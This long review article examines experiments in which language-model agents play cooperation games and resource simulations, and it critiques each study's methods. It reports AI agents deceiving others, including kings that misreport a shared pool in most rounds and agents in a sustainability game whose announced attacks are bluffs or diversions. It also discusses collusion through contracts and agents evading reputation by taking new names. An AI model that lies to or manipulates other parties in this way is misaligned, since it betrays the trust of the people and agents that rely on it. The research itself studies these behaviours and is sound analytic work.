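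Buscemi and colleagues then tried more extreme identities. An agent playing Adolf Hitler consistently betrayed its partner, and one playing Mahatma Gandhi consistently cooperated. They also retold the prisoner's dilemma as a plane crash in which survivors had to decide whether to hunt together, and described starvation instead of giving numbers. They report that cooperation stayed as high as before, although they give no figures and elsewhere describe defection as the usual outcome. When asked, the models recognised the disguised game as a prisoner's dilemma.

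The personality instruction had just as strong an effect in the three-player public goods game in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*. Agents with a selfish personality almost never contributed, with rates of zero for GPT-4o, about 1 per cent for Mistral Large and about 2 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper attributes Claude's few contributions to a cooperative tendency from its training, but a difference of one or two points in a handful of runs is weak evidence for that.

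These selfish agents were also playing correctly, given their instructions. The prompt told every agent, whatever its personality, to maximise its own payoff. Each point contributed returned at most 0.97 points to the contributor, so keeping everything was best. Agents with a cooperative personality had a harder task, because their inclination to contribute conflicted with this goal.

### The language of the prompt

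Language made the most difference when the instructions conflicted in this way. Selfish agents contributed almost nothing in English or Vietnamese, but cooperative agents contributed up to 29 percentage points more in English. GPT-4o showed the largest gap, while Mistral Large behaved almost identically in the two languages.

The paper suggests that each language carries cultural associations from the training data, but its evidence is contradictory. According to the main text, prompts in Arabic and Vietnamese led to the most unconditional defection in the prisoner's dilemma. According to the appendix, English prompts did, and Vietnamese prompts led to the most unconditional cooperation. The cultural explanation is weak if it can account for both results.

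Some of the gap may come from misunderstanding. When the penalties in the Vietnamese prisoner's dilemma were very small, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise rather than minimise them. An agent making that mistake could look uncooperative without being selfish.

Buscemi and colleagues took more care over translation, having native speakers correct every machine-translated prompt, and still found differences between languages. Penalties in the prisoner's dilemma were generally lower in English, especially for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the Battle of the Sexes, all four models cooperated most in French. So a language that makes a model more cooperative in one game may not do so in another.

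### Friends, executives and colleagues

One of the earliest experiments is still among the most useful for separating the effect of a game's story from the effect of its payoffs. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, which are now of historical interest only, on four two-player games, each presented with five different stories. The players were heads of state at a summit, chief executives at a meeting, industry leaders discussing environmental rules, friends seeking a compromise, or colleagues competing for a promotion. Each model played every combination of game and story 300 times.

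GPT-4's choices depended mainly on the game. In four of the five stories, it usually cooperated in two of the games and defected in the other two. In the fifth, set among friends, it always cooperated, even in the prisoner's dilemma. It cited the value of a lasting relationship, so the story had evidently led it to consider future interactions, even though the game had none and the instructions ruled out such considerations.

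GPT-3.5 responded more to the story than to the game, but only weakly to either. The paper scores how much each story and game helps to predict a model's choices. These scores add up to about 0.05 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.46 for LLaMa-2 and 0.88 for GPT-4. Most of GPT-3.5's behaviour reflected a general tendency to defect.

In the fourth game, Prisoner's Delight, a selfish player always cooperates, while a rivalrous one has a reason to defect. A public goods game with a return above 1 separates the two kinds of player in the same way.

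GPT-4 cooperated every time in this game, even in the story about colleagues competing for a promotion that only one of them can win. That story didn't lead it to give up points to get ahead of the other player. GPT-3.5 often defected, which Lorè and Heydari say might indicate spite, but it did so in all five stories, so the promotion can't be the cause. GPT-3.5 also made basic mathematical errors and often failed to identify its best reply, so confusion is at least as likely as spite.

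### Whether a label can make a game zero-sum

Assigned personalities and stated goals had the largest effects in these experiments, sometimes moving a model from regular cooperation to almost none. But some models in the interrogation game cooperated less when the prompt called them cooperative. Advice may have as large an effect, but the bidding experiment can't show how much of the cooperation came from it. The effects of language and of the opponent's name depend so much on the model and the format that a single average would be misleading.

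Labels and stories usually had smaller or less consistent effects. The main exceptions are that GPT-4 cooperated unconditionally among friends and that models in GT-HarmBench nearly always defected in the prisoner's dilemma when it was presented without the story. A selfish player would defect in a prisoner's dilemma, as would a rivalrous one, so neither result shows a model treating a game as zero-sum.

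None of the experiments described here shows a model playing rivalrously because of a label alone, and most of them couldn't have shown it. Teo's competitive prompt also gives the model a selfish goal, and in his game the same choice is best for selfish and rivalrous players. Their best choices do differ in Prisoner's Delight, but the models Lorè and Heydari tested are too old to be strong evidence about current ones.

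A public goods game with a return of 1.2 would test this directly. One prompt could call it a decision task among participants and another a contest among rivals, with both telling the model to earn as many tokens as possible regardless of what the others earn. A selfish model should contribute all 20 tokens under either prompt. If a model could say correctly which choice earned more, but contributed less only when the others were called rivals, it would be giving up tokens because of the wording.

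## Experiments that change the rules

Changing a game's rules, unlike changing its wording, can change which choice is best for a selfish player. For instance, a player who has to compensate the others for taking too much may earn more by taking less. A group can then do well even if none of its members is generous. Three recent studies changed the rules in different ways. One let players make cooperation more profitable, another gave one player more power than the rest, and the third left players to discover the payoffs for themselves.

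### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four rules that game theorists have proposed for getting selfish players to cooperate. They tried each rule in four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.
- In the public goods game, three players each have one point to keep or contribute. Each contributed point returns half a point to every player.
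- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers choose a price from 2 to 5. Equal prices earn each seller that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the dearer one earns the lower price minus 2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

Selfish players do badly in all four games when they play only once. The sellers, for example, would earn 5 each if both charged the top price, but each gains by undercutting the other until both charge 2. The prisoner's dilemma alone is enough to show how each rule changes this outcome.

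In the repeated game, the same two players have a 0.8 chance of meeting again after each round, and they can see what happened in the last three rounds. Defecting against a cooperative partner gains 1 point, but the partner can retaliate in a later round. A 0.8 chance of another round is high enough for the threat of retaliation to deter a selfish player.

Under reputation, players get a new partner every round and see that partner's record. Defecting still gains 1 point, but now only strangers can punish it, and they can misread the record, since a player that defected last round may have exploited an innocent partner or punished a guilty one. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested two versions of the record. The short version covers the partner's own recent rounds. The long version also covers the recent rounds of the players the partner met, and of the players they met.

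A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everybody knows in advance. For example, the plan might be to cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone.

| Own payoff | Other player delegates | Other player defects | Other player cooperates without delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
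| Delegate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate without delegating | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the other player delegates too.

A contract makes payments depend on what the players do. If each player who defects must pay the other 2 points, a defector facing a cooperator ends with 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator ends with 2 instead of 0. If both defect, the payments cancel and each ends with 1. Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. The payments are zero-sum, since they only move points between the players, but they lead selfish players to the outcome with the higher total.

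The agents had to invent their own mediators and contracts. Each agent proposed one, then voted for every proposal it approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won. A contract took effect only if the players also accepted it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that rational players can sustain full cooperation under each of these rules, although the proof for the short record uses a weaker kind of equilibrium. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the rules do not guarantee cooperation. Players can still distrust every partner, refuse to delegate and reject every contract.

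### How well the rules worked

The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 with little reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. None of these was among the strongest models by October 2026. Every model was instructed to maximise its own points, in a prompt that did not name the games and gave the options neutral labels. The models played in every combination, three times each, and made more than 50,000 decisions.

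In the table, 0 is what players earn on average if everyone defects, and 100 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Average earnings | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation, short record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Reputation, long record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
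| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

Without an added rule, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Tewolde and colleagues point out that these included models that don't reason before answering, whereas earlier studies had mainly found reasoning models to be uncooperative. The selfish goal in the prompt may explain the difference, since Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues didn't give their models one.

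The effects of the rules differed most in the public goods game, where contracts recovered 88 per cent of the possible gain and repetition recovered only 33 per cent. The game has three players, so anyone who stops contributing in order to punish a free-rider also hurts the third player, who may have done nothing wrong, whereas a contract can charge only the free-rider.

The next table gives each model's own earnings on the same scale, averaged over the four games.

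| Model | No added rule | Repetition | Reputation, short record | Reputation, long record | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 62 | 38 | 27 | 86 | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 9 | 63 | 28 | 15 | 87 | 106 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 13 | 65 | 20 | 9 | 85 | 114 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 59 | 33 | 28 | 76 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | −13 | 50 | 34 | 26 | 24 | 45 |
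| Qwen3-30B | 9 | 54 | 40 | 32 | 58 | 78 |

A low score doesn't mean that a model defected. GPT-4o scored below zero without a rule because it cooperated about half the time in most games and the others took advantage of it. Gemini scored above 100 with contracts because it collected payments on top of its share. A contract can evidently raise the group's total and still leave one signatory worse off than with no contract. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than each player gets when everyone contributes. Tewolde and colleagues call Claude overly nice, though its average has a margin of error of 0.62.

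GPT-4o did badly with mediators because it often failed to delegate to them. In some cases it identified one option as best whatever the other players did, but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". The random choice was a mistake by its own analysis, and neither selfishness nor rivalry explains it.

A group uses only one proposal, so not every agent has to be good at designing rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation the best choice regardless of what the other player did, and in the public goods game 94 per cent did. At least one proposal usually won everybody's approval. The trust game was harder, and only 50 to 67 per cent of the contracts that models other than Claude proposed for it would have worked.

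### Why cooperation fails when partners change

Repetition recovered 59 per cent of the possible gain when partners stayed together. When partners changed every round, the figure fell to 32 per cent with the short record and 23 per cent with the long one. The long record should have helped, because it lets a player distinguish exploitation from punishment.

The models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. They therefore had little to gain from building a good record. In a fixed pair, by contrast, each player controls most of what its partner remembers, and two cooperators can keep cooperating without being disrupted by defectors elsewhere.

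Early defections made matters worse, because they appeared in a record that later partners read. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except the two Gemini versions defected in 50 to 100 per cent of their first moves under reputation. Gemini seems to have lost points because of its better start. With the long record, it averaged 0.95 points in the public goods game with reasoning and 0.99 without. A player that keeps its point can't end with less than 1, so Gemini must have contributed to groups that returned less than it put in.

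Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble using a long history. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation tended to work better when the record covered fewer rounds. It also tended to work better when the game was less likely to continue, the opposite of what we would expect if players were weighing future losses. In the Stag Hunt, however, groups with a short record earned 4.96 of a possible 5 points, more than under any other rule. Players in that game need only reassurance that the others will cooperate. The models could apparently get that reassurance from a record, but couldn't use a record to reward and punish the right partners.

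### Keeping the models that earn most

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model earned more. They began with equal shares of all six models and let each share grow or shrink over 1,000 steps, depending on how much the model earned against the current mix.

Without an added rule, this pressure lowered average earnings from 7 to 2 per cent of the possible gain, because GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, lost to the others and disappeared. With repetition, a mediator or contracts, the same pressure raised earnings to between 99 and 100 per cent. Tewolde and colleagues left out reputation because the reputation games don't pair models in a way that allows the calculation.

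In the repeated public goods game, a model that cooperates with cooperators does well once it has enough of them around it. Mixed groups earned only a third of the possible gain because some members kept defecting. As the successful models spread, they increasingly met one another. Against the final mix, Claude and the two Gemini versions each earned at least 1.49 of a possible 1.5 points, while the other three models earned between 1.24 and 1.31.

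Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the rules are robust against strong models. The simulation supports a weaker claim, because it only changes how common the six models are. The models don't learn, and the simulation doesn't include an agent trained to exploit the others, though a user who wanted to earn more might introduce one.

### Giving one agent more power

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, all players have the same options. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) studies what happens to a shared resource when one agent has more power than the others. Its simulation, SovSim, adapts a one-round laboratory experiment from 2011 by Cox, Ostrom and Walker and extends it to twelve rounds.

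Four copies of a model share a pool of 120 dollars. Each can take up to 30 dollars a round, and whatever remains doubles, up to the original 120. The group can therefore take 60 dollars a round indefinitely, or 15 each. If less than 12 dollars remains, the pool is gone for good. An agent's payoff for the round is

(own withdrawal ÷ 3) + (money left in the pool ÷ 4).

Borah ran the game in four versions:

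- In the equal game, all four agents choose at the same time.
- A boss chooses last, after seeing what the other three have taken, but has the same limit of 30 dollars.
- A king also chooses last and can take everything that is left.
- A king with control of information also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and may lie about it.

The equal game is easier than GovSim's fishery because an agent earns more by leaving a dollar that the pool needs for its recovery than by taking it, even if the agents are going to empty the pool next round. The agent gets 25 cents now and about 17 cents later if it leaves the dollar, compared with 33 cents if it takes it. Llama-3.3-70B's groups earned exactly 920 dollars, the amount four agents get by taking 15 dollars each per round for eleven rounds and emptying the pool in the twelfth.

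Borah tested eleven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, o3, o4-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok-4.1, Mistral-Large-3, Gemini-3.1-Flash and Gemma-3-27B. Each model played five runs per version, and the agents couldn't talk to each other. By October 2026, stronger models had overtaken all eleven.

| Survival rate | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
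| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average fall against equal power, all eleven models | – | 34.5% | 72.7% | 87.3% |

Of the other five models, only Gemini-3.1-Flash always sustained the pool under a king. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral letters made no meaningful difference to GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, so their behavior depended on the rule rather than the labels.

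The limit on withdrawals mattered most. Across the six models, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds under a boss and 4.5 under a king. When the king could lie, it lasted 3.8 rounds, but that further drop could easily be chance. These kings misreported the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by understating it, which gives the others a reason to take less.

### Why the kings drained the pool

A selfish king should have preserved the pool, so greed doesn't explain an early collapse. If the other three agents take 15 dollars each, a king that takes the remaining 75 in the first round earns 25 dollars and then nothing. It would earn 245 dollars by taking 15 for eleven rounds and emptying the pool in the twelfth. Rivalry doesn't explain an early collapse either, because the king finishes 20 dollars ahead of each of the others in both cases.

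GPT-4o-mini's kings took 72.60 dollars on average in the first round. Yet when asked separately which paid more over several rounds, the six models chose the sustainable plan over immediate withdrawal 92 to 96 per cent of the time. The kings seem to have maximised the payoff for the current round, where each dollar taken is worth a third and each dollar left only a quarter. After the others had taken 45 dollars, Llama's kings took exactly 60, the sustainable amount for the whole group. They may have overlooked what the others had taken.

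The king wasn't always the main cause of overuse. Borah compares first-round play with that of the human subjects and reports that the money "peasants leave" in the pool was 3 dollars for o4-mini. Three peasants who can take at most 30 dollars each can't reduce 120 dollars to 3, so the figure must be what each left of its own allowance. On that reading, o4-mini's peasants together took 81 dollars before the king moved, well over the sustainable 60.

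This weakens Borah's conclusion that the dominant agent's behaviour drives the collapses. Borah supports it with a strong correlation (−0.86) between the share of the remaining pool that the leader takes and how long the pool lasts. But a leader that takes nearly everything ends the game in that round by definition, so some correlation is built in.

GPT-4o's kings came closest to the selfish optimum. They took about 15 dollars a round until the eleventh and about 75 in the last round, when they explained that sustainability no longer mattered. Borah ranks GPT-4o as the most cooperative model under unequal power, but a competent selfish king would have played almost the same way.

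Two people also classified a sample of the agents' explanations as prosocial or individualistic. They had no category for wanting to finish ahead, so the exercise couldn't have detected rivalry.

### Learning the payoffs from experience

In most such experiments, including SovSim, the agents know the payoff formula. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) withheld it in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, arguing that people who share a real fishery rarely know how their actions translate into income, and that a model may have memorised the right answer to a standard game.

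Each round of their lake simulation has four steps:

1. Every agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing. Its catch depends on that effort and on how many fish are left. It also eats a fixed amount, and it starves if its savings run out.
2. An agent can pay to punish another after seeing what a few of its neighbours did and earned.
3. It can adjust its own approach in the light of what worked for those neighbours.
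4. Each agent proposes a rule for the group in plain words, everyone votes, and all agents see the winning rule before they fish again.

The rule is a shared norm, enforced only when agents choose to punish. Agents start with a belief, such as that they should preserve the lake for future generations or catch as much as possible while fish are abundant. Gupta and colleagues call these beliefs altruistic and selfish, and they tested groups of each kind and groups split evenly between the two.

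They also varied how fast the fish regrow. The most a group can take every round without shrinking the stock is 5 per cent of the lake's capacity in the harsh version and 15 per cent in the rich one, compared with 50 per cent in GovSim. A run ends when the group overfishes or the first agent starves, so taking too little can end a run just as taking too much can. Each condition had ten runs of at most 50 rounds.

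In the harsh lake, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer with altruistic beliefs, while smaller models failed early regardless of their starting beliefs. However, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B were the only two models that differed significantly from each other. In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 outlasted all six other models and often reached round 50, while Claude and GPT-4o typically stopped at about round 30. Smaller models tended to survive longer with selfish beliefs, because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little to eat. Model choice explained 28 per cent of the variation in survival in the rich lake, and starting beliefs explained 2 per cent.

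The norms help explain DeepSeek-R1's lead. Its groups soon changed the level of effort they recommended, and after round 40 they cautiously raised it. GPT-4o's groups kept recommending nearly the same effort. Agreement among the agents wasn't enough, because a group can agree on a rule that doesn't suit its lake. The agents in Claude's groups had very similar norms, but their groups still ended earlier.

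Gupta and colleagues then removed voting, learning from neighbours, or both, for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, groups with only learning 17.6, and groups with only voting 27.1. Selfish groups with only voting lasted 38.2 rounds. Learning from successful neighbours can do harm because the agent with the most fish today may be the one emptying the lake. Voting didn't help every model equally, and with voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds, about half as long as those of the other two models.

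The conclusions about punishment rest on a simulation with programmed agents, in which Gupta and colleagues showed that cooperation fades without punishment, but the tests with language models left punishment switched on. These tests also had no comparison group that knew the payoff function, so they don't show how much the missing information mattered. Recording how often agents give up some of their own payoff to punish a neighbour that has followed the norm would add a test of rivalry, since such punishment protects nothing.

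### What each rule needs in practice

A rule that works in a simulation may be impossible to apply elsewhere, because someone would have to track every move and carry out every payment, which the simulation software does automatically.

| Rule | What has to be observable | What has to be enforceable | What identities have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The partner's past moves | Nothing | Stay the same from round to round |
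| Reputation | Every player's past moves and partners | Nothing, but the record must be accurate | Follow a player from partner to partner |
| Mediator | Who has delegated | The mediator's published plan | Last for one game |
| Contract | The actions that trigger payments | The payments | Last until everyone has paid |
| Limit on withdrawals | Each withdrawal | The limit | Stop one user from posing as several |
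| Voted norm | The norm, and catches if agents are to punish violations | Nothing | Give each agent a single vote |

Stable identities are especially hard to maintain for software agents, because an operator can easily restart an agent under a new name. In CoopEval, partners treated agents with a blank record better than agents with a cooperative one, so an agent would have gained by taking a new name after every round. Reputation systems therefore need a registry that ties each agent to its operator, or a rule that newcomers must earn trust.

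Contracts and mediators work with strangers but need an authority to enforce them. If a player could delegate and then defect anyway, the mediator's promise would be worthless, and an agent has no reason to keep a contract if nobody can enforce the penalty. Whoever writes a contract must also know the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of 2 points makes cooperation the best choice, but with a penalty of 0.8 a defector still gets 2.2 points against a cooperator, more than the 2 it would get by cooperating. Agents sharing a lake like the one in Gupta and colleagues' study would have to find the right penalty by trial and error.

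A limit on withdrawals requires the least of the agents. The operator of a shared server or battery can refuse requests above the limit without judging anyone's motives. But the limit has to suit the group. In Borah's experiment, the boss could take no more than 30 dollars, yet four agents taking 30 each would still empty the pool in one round.

Tewolde and colleagues warn that these rules can also support collusion, a risk already visible in the low bids for network capacity. For example, a contract that required two real shops to charge a high price would hurt their customers.

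### Cooperative agents or good incentives

The good outcomes in CoopEval mainly reflect the incentives the models faced. Models that defected almost every time without a rule cooperated when a contract or mediator made cooperation profitable. A separate model sorted the explanations for their moves into 15 types, and the most common were about the agent's own payoff and equilibrium play. The explanations almost never mentioned a wish to beat the other player. They fit the moves, but the prompt had asked for selfish play, so they don't show what the models would have aimed for without that instruction.

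But incentives weren't enough on their own. In theory, rational players could have cooperated fully in the reputation setting, and a selfish king could have earned far more by preserving the pool. The models failed in both cases. An agent has to recognise that restraint benefits it before the incentive can work, so a good outcome is some evidence of competence even when it isn't evidence of goodwill.

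The simplest way to look for goodwill is to remove the rule for a final round, when cooperating means losing points, and see which agents still cooperate.

A contract can also separate selfish play from rivalrous play if the penalty is the right size. With a penalty of 2 points in the prisoner's dilemma, a defector finishes behind a cooperator, so selfish and rivalrous players both cooperate. With a penalty of 1.2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1.8 points and leaves the other player with 1.2. A selfish player would still cooperate, because cooperating earns 2 points, but a rivalrous player would defect, giving up 0.2 points to finish 0.6 ahead.

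## Long strategy simulations with attack, scarcity and elimination

An agent in a resource game usually makes only one or two kinds of decision each round, even when the game includes contracts, mediators or a king. In longer strategy simulations, it can also build factories, raise armies, steal food, launch missiles or undercut a competitor, sometimes over hundreds of turns. Some of these simulations let one player eliminate another, so an agent can openly try to beat the others.

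The extra freedom makes the results harder to interpret. Researchers haven't calculated how a perfectly selfish player would act, so they can't measure how far an agent departs from selfish play. Long games are also expensive, so researchers run few of them. Many of these games have a declared winner, which gives an agent a reason to harm its rivals even if it cares only about its own result.

### The sustainability game

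The sustainability game combines military competition with a shared environment. Coloured blocks represent everything the players have:

- Green blocks are sustainable industry.
- Black blocks are polluting industry, which is more profitable.
- Red blocks are military power.
- Brown blocks are the biosphere, which all players depend on and nobody owns.

Each turn, players use their industry to make more blocks, and they can convert blocks between black and green. They can also attack a neighbour, which is any player linked to them in a network. If the brown blocks run out, everyone loses. If one player eliminates all the others, that player wins alone. If several players last until the final turn, they all win.

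*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) gives exact rules for combat. An attacker wins if it has more red blocks than its target. Both sides then lose as many red blocks as the target had, and the attacker takes one block of industry for each red block it has left, starting with black industry blocks. A player with no industry is out of the game.

Suppose two players each have 5 black and 10 green blocks, but one has 12 red blocks and the other has 5. If the stronger player attacks, both lose 5 red blocks. The attacker has 7 left, so it takes all 5 of the defender's black blocks and 2 of its green ones. It would have needed 20 red blocks to eliminate its neighbour in a single attack.

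Each turn, the biosphere loses one brown block for every black block in the game and one for every red block a player holds in excess of their green blocks. An arms race can therefore destroy the biosphere even if nobody builds polluting industry. A battle can slow the damage because it destroys red blocks on both sides. In the example, the two players used up 12 brown blocks a turn before the attack and 10 afterwards.

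### Agents with and without a strategy

Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game*, ran the game with 5 to 30 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model from 2024. The biosphere began with 2,000 brown blocks, and a game could last 100 turns. In this version, players could also repair the environment by using one green block to produce two brown ones.

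The researchers wrote seven strategies and put them into the agents' prompts. A "green" agent builds almost only green blocks, uses them mainly to restore the biosphere, and attacks only when it is certain to win. A "killer" builds as many red blocks as possible and ignores forecasts about the environment. A "drillbaby" agent splits its production between black and red blocks and always attacks weaker neighbours.

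| Strategies in the group | Runs in which several agents lasted to the end |
|---|---|
| All seven, mixed | About 2 of 50 |
| Green and killer, mixed | About 1 of 50 |
| Green only | 50 of 50 |
| None prescribed | 38.78% |

The paper doesn't give the number of successful runs for the two mixed groups, but its averages and spreads are consistent with two and one, respectively. The figure for agents without a strategy corresponds to 19 of 49 runs.

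When all seven strategies were present, drillbaby agents lasted longest on average, followed by killers, and green agents died first. Most of these groups ended with the loss of the biosphere or a single survivor, so an aggressive agent could outlast its neighbours and still lose. When killers were the only other type, green agents survived much longer, probably because more of their neighbours were peaceful.

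The perfect record of the all-green groups shows that GPT-4o-mini could follow a recipe for sustainability. It is only weak evidence of the model's own inclinations, because the prompt supplied the recipe, much as the sentence about sustainable catches did in GovSim. For the same reason, a killer that attacks its neighbours isn't evidence that the model is rivalrous.

The agents without a strategy are more informative. None of them eliminated all the others, which suggests they had little inclination to win alone, and Bertolotti and colleagues conclude that unguided models can spontaneously reach a sustainable balance. But the biosphere collapsed in 61 per cent of these runs. The design also made it hard for an agent to build an army for a particular later attack, because agents decided about production and attack in separate prompts and didn't remember their own earlier moves.

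Short forecasts probably explain many of the collapses. The simulation gave each agent a forecast of the biosphere, with a length chosen at random from 1 to 10 turns. The forecast averaged 7.2 turns in runs where several agents survived and 3.4 in runs that ended in collapse. Greed is an unlikely explanation for that gap, because the model and the rest of the prompt were the same in both groups of runs. Bertolotti and colleagues also credit sparser networks, but for these runs they report more links per agent among the survivors (3.6) than among the groups that collapsed (2.9).

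### A false promise of regrowth

Bhandary and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5-mini. They falsely told the agents that green industry could create new brown blocks, and disabled that action in the simulation. Green industry could still prevent some damage, but nothing could restore what the players had used up.

Twenty agents played for up to 40 turns. Each started with 5 black, 5 red and 10 green blocks, and had about five neighbours. At these starting values the group uses up 100 brown blocks a turn, so an initial stock of 2,000 would last 20 turns if nobody changed anything. If every agent converted its 5 black blocks to green at the start and kept no more red blocks than green ones, the stock would stop shrinking. All 20 agents could then survive, even with the experiment's smallest stock of 1,000.

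Many groups fell far short of this. In 48 of the first 96 runs, agents couldn't see what their neighbours owned, and 39 of those runs ended in extinction. Showing agents their neighbours' blocks almost tripled the number of attacks, but the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 3.5 to 22.6 per cent. The destruction of red blocks may explain some of this increase. Agents could also pick weaker targets, and each elimination left one fewer agent producing black and red blocks.

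The researchers also tested the effect of telling agents the size of the biosphere every turn. Groups that started with 10,000 brown blocks kept 73 per cent of the stock without this information and 57 per cent with it, perhaps because agents who knew that plenty remained saw less need for restraint. At least for these groups, the results contradict the paper's abstract, according to which the information reduced depletion.

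Groups with 2,000 blocks went extinct in all ten runs, whether or not they knew the size of the stock. The paper attributes this to the limited stock, but under its own rules, converting to green quickly would have saved them. The agents may have delayed because they believed they could repair the damage later. The agents didn't know the truth about regrowth in any run, so the experiment can't show how much harm the false belief did.

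### Announced attacks and broken announcements

In most of the later runs, agents could announce to their neighbours whom, if anyone, they intended to attack on the next turn. The percentages in the paper are consistent with 15 runs without these announcements and 60 with them.

| | Without announcements | With announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Runs ending in extinction | 40% | 7% |
| Runs with several survivors | 60% | 88% |
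| Runs with one survivor | 0% | 5% |
| Biosphere left at the end | 26% | 42% |
| Agents counted as surviving | 65% | 35% |
| Attacks per run | 303 | 334 |

Bhandary and colleagues conclude that announcements reorganise conflict without reducing it, saving the biosphere but causing the loss of many individual agents. The conclusion about lost agents is doubtful. A 65 per cent survival rate without announcements is impossible if 40 per cent of those runs killed everyone, so the measure must include agents that were still in the game when the biosphere ran out. With those agents excluded, between 25 and 60 per cent of agents reached the end without announcements, and between 28 and 35 per cent with them. These ranges overlap, so the published figures don't show which group lost more agents.

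The agents' next move differed from what they had announced 44 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent when the prompt said they were allowed to lie. Most mismatches were bluffs, in which an agent threatened an attack and didn't carry it out, or diversions, in which it named one target and attacked another. Permission to lie raised diversions from 17 to 34 per cent of announcements.

The paper counts all these mismatches as lies, but some may be changes of mind. By the next turn, the target may have built a larger army or lost its industry to someone else, and an agent that calls off a hopeless attack hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. The effect of permission is better evidence of deliberate deception, because circumstances change in both conditions. Privately asking agents about their plans when they make an announcement would distinguish lies from changes of mind.

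Only 0.4 to 2 per cent of announcements promised peace and came before an attack. This is a share of all announcements, so it could be low simply because agents rarely promised peace, even if they often broke those promises.

Some groups could also see a record of how truthful each neighbour had been. None of these groups went extinct, compared with 13 per cent of those that had announcements but no record. The record hardly affected how often agents lied or attacked. Surprisingly, groups that were allowed to lie also had a better-preserved biosphere and more surviving agents. Both effects need repeating before anyone relies on them, because each combination had only about 15 runs and the whole project came out of a five-day workshop in June 2026.

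An attack in this game captures industry and removes a threat, so it isn't a clear sign of rivalry. Agents that follow fixed numerical rules, without a language model, could reproduce much of the groups' overall behaviour, including how often they attacked. An attack on a neighbour with nothing worth taking and no army to fear would be a better sign of rivalry, because the attacker would gain only the removal of a rival.

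### Food shortage in an isolated town

*Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) simulates a robot and two humans, one of them the robot's owner, trapped in a town where no more food will arrive. Each starts with 15 units of food. To stay healthy, an agent has to eat three one-unit meals a day. It loses one health point for every meal it misses and dies when its health reaches zero.

The study tested five models, all from 2025 or earlier, as the robot, while GPT-4o controlled both humans. Each model played three games, and a separate system labelled ethical violations in them.

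| Robot's model | Days survived | Food left at death (of 15) | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 | 12.0 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.0 | 12.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.3 | 10.3 | 0 |

All the robots starved with most of their food uneaten. GPT-4o left more than DeepSeek-R1 did, although Chen and colleagues contrast the restraint of OpenAI's models, with GPT-4o as the example, with the hoarding of DeepSeek's. Fifteen units are enough food for five full days, and on average the robots died before they needed anyone else's.

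The prompt may have caused much of this. Its rules require three meals a day, but its description of the robot's habits mentions only dinner at about five o'clock. In a daily plan printed in the appendix, the robot monitors supplies, checks on the humans, holds discussions and eats one meal. A robot with 3 health points that eats once a day dies on the second day.

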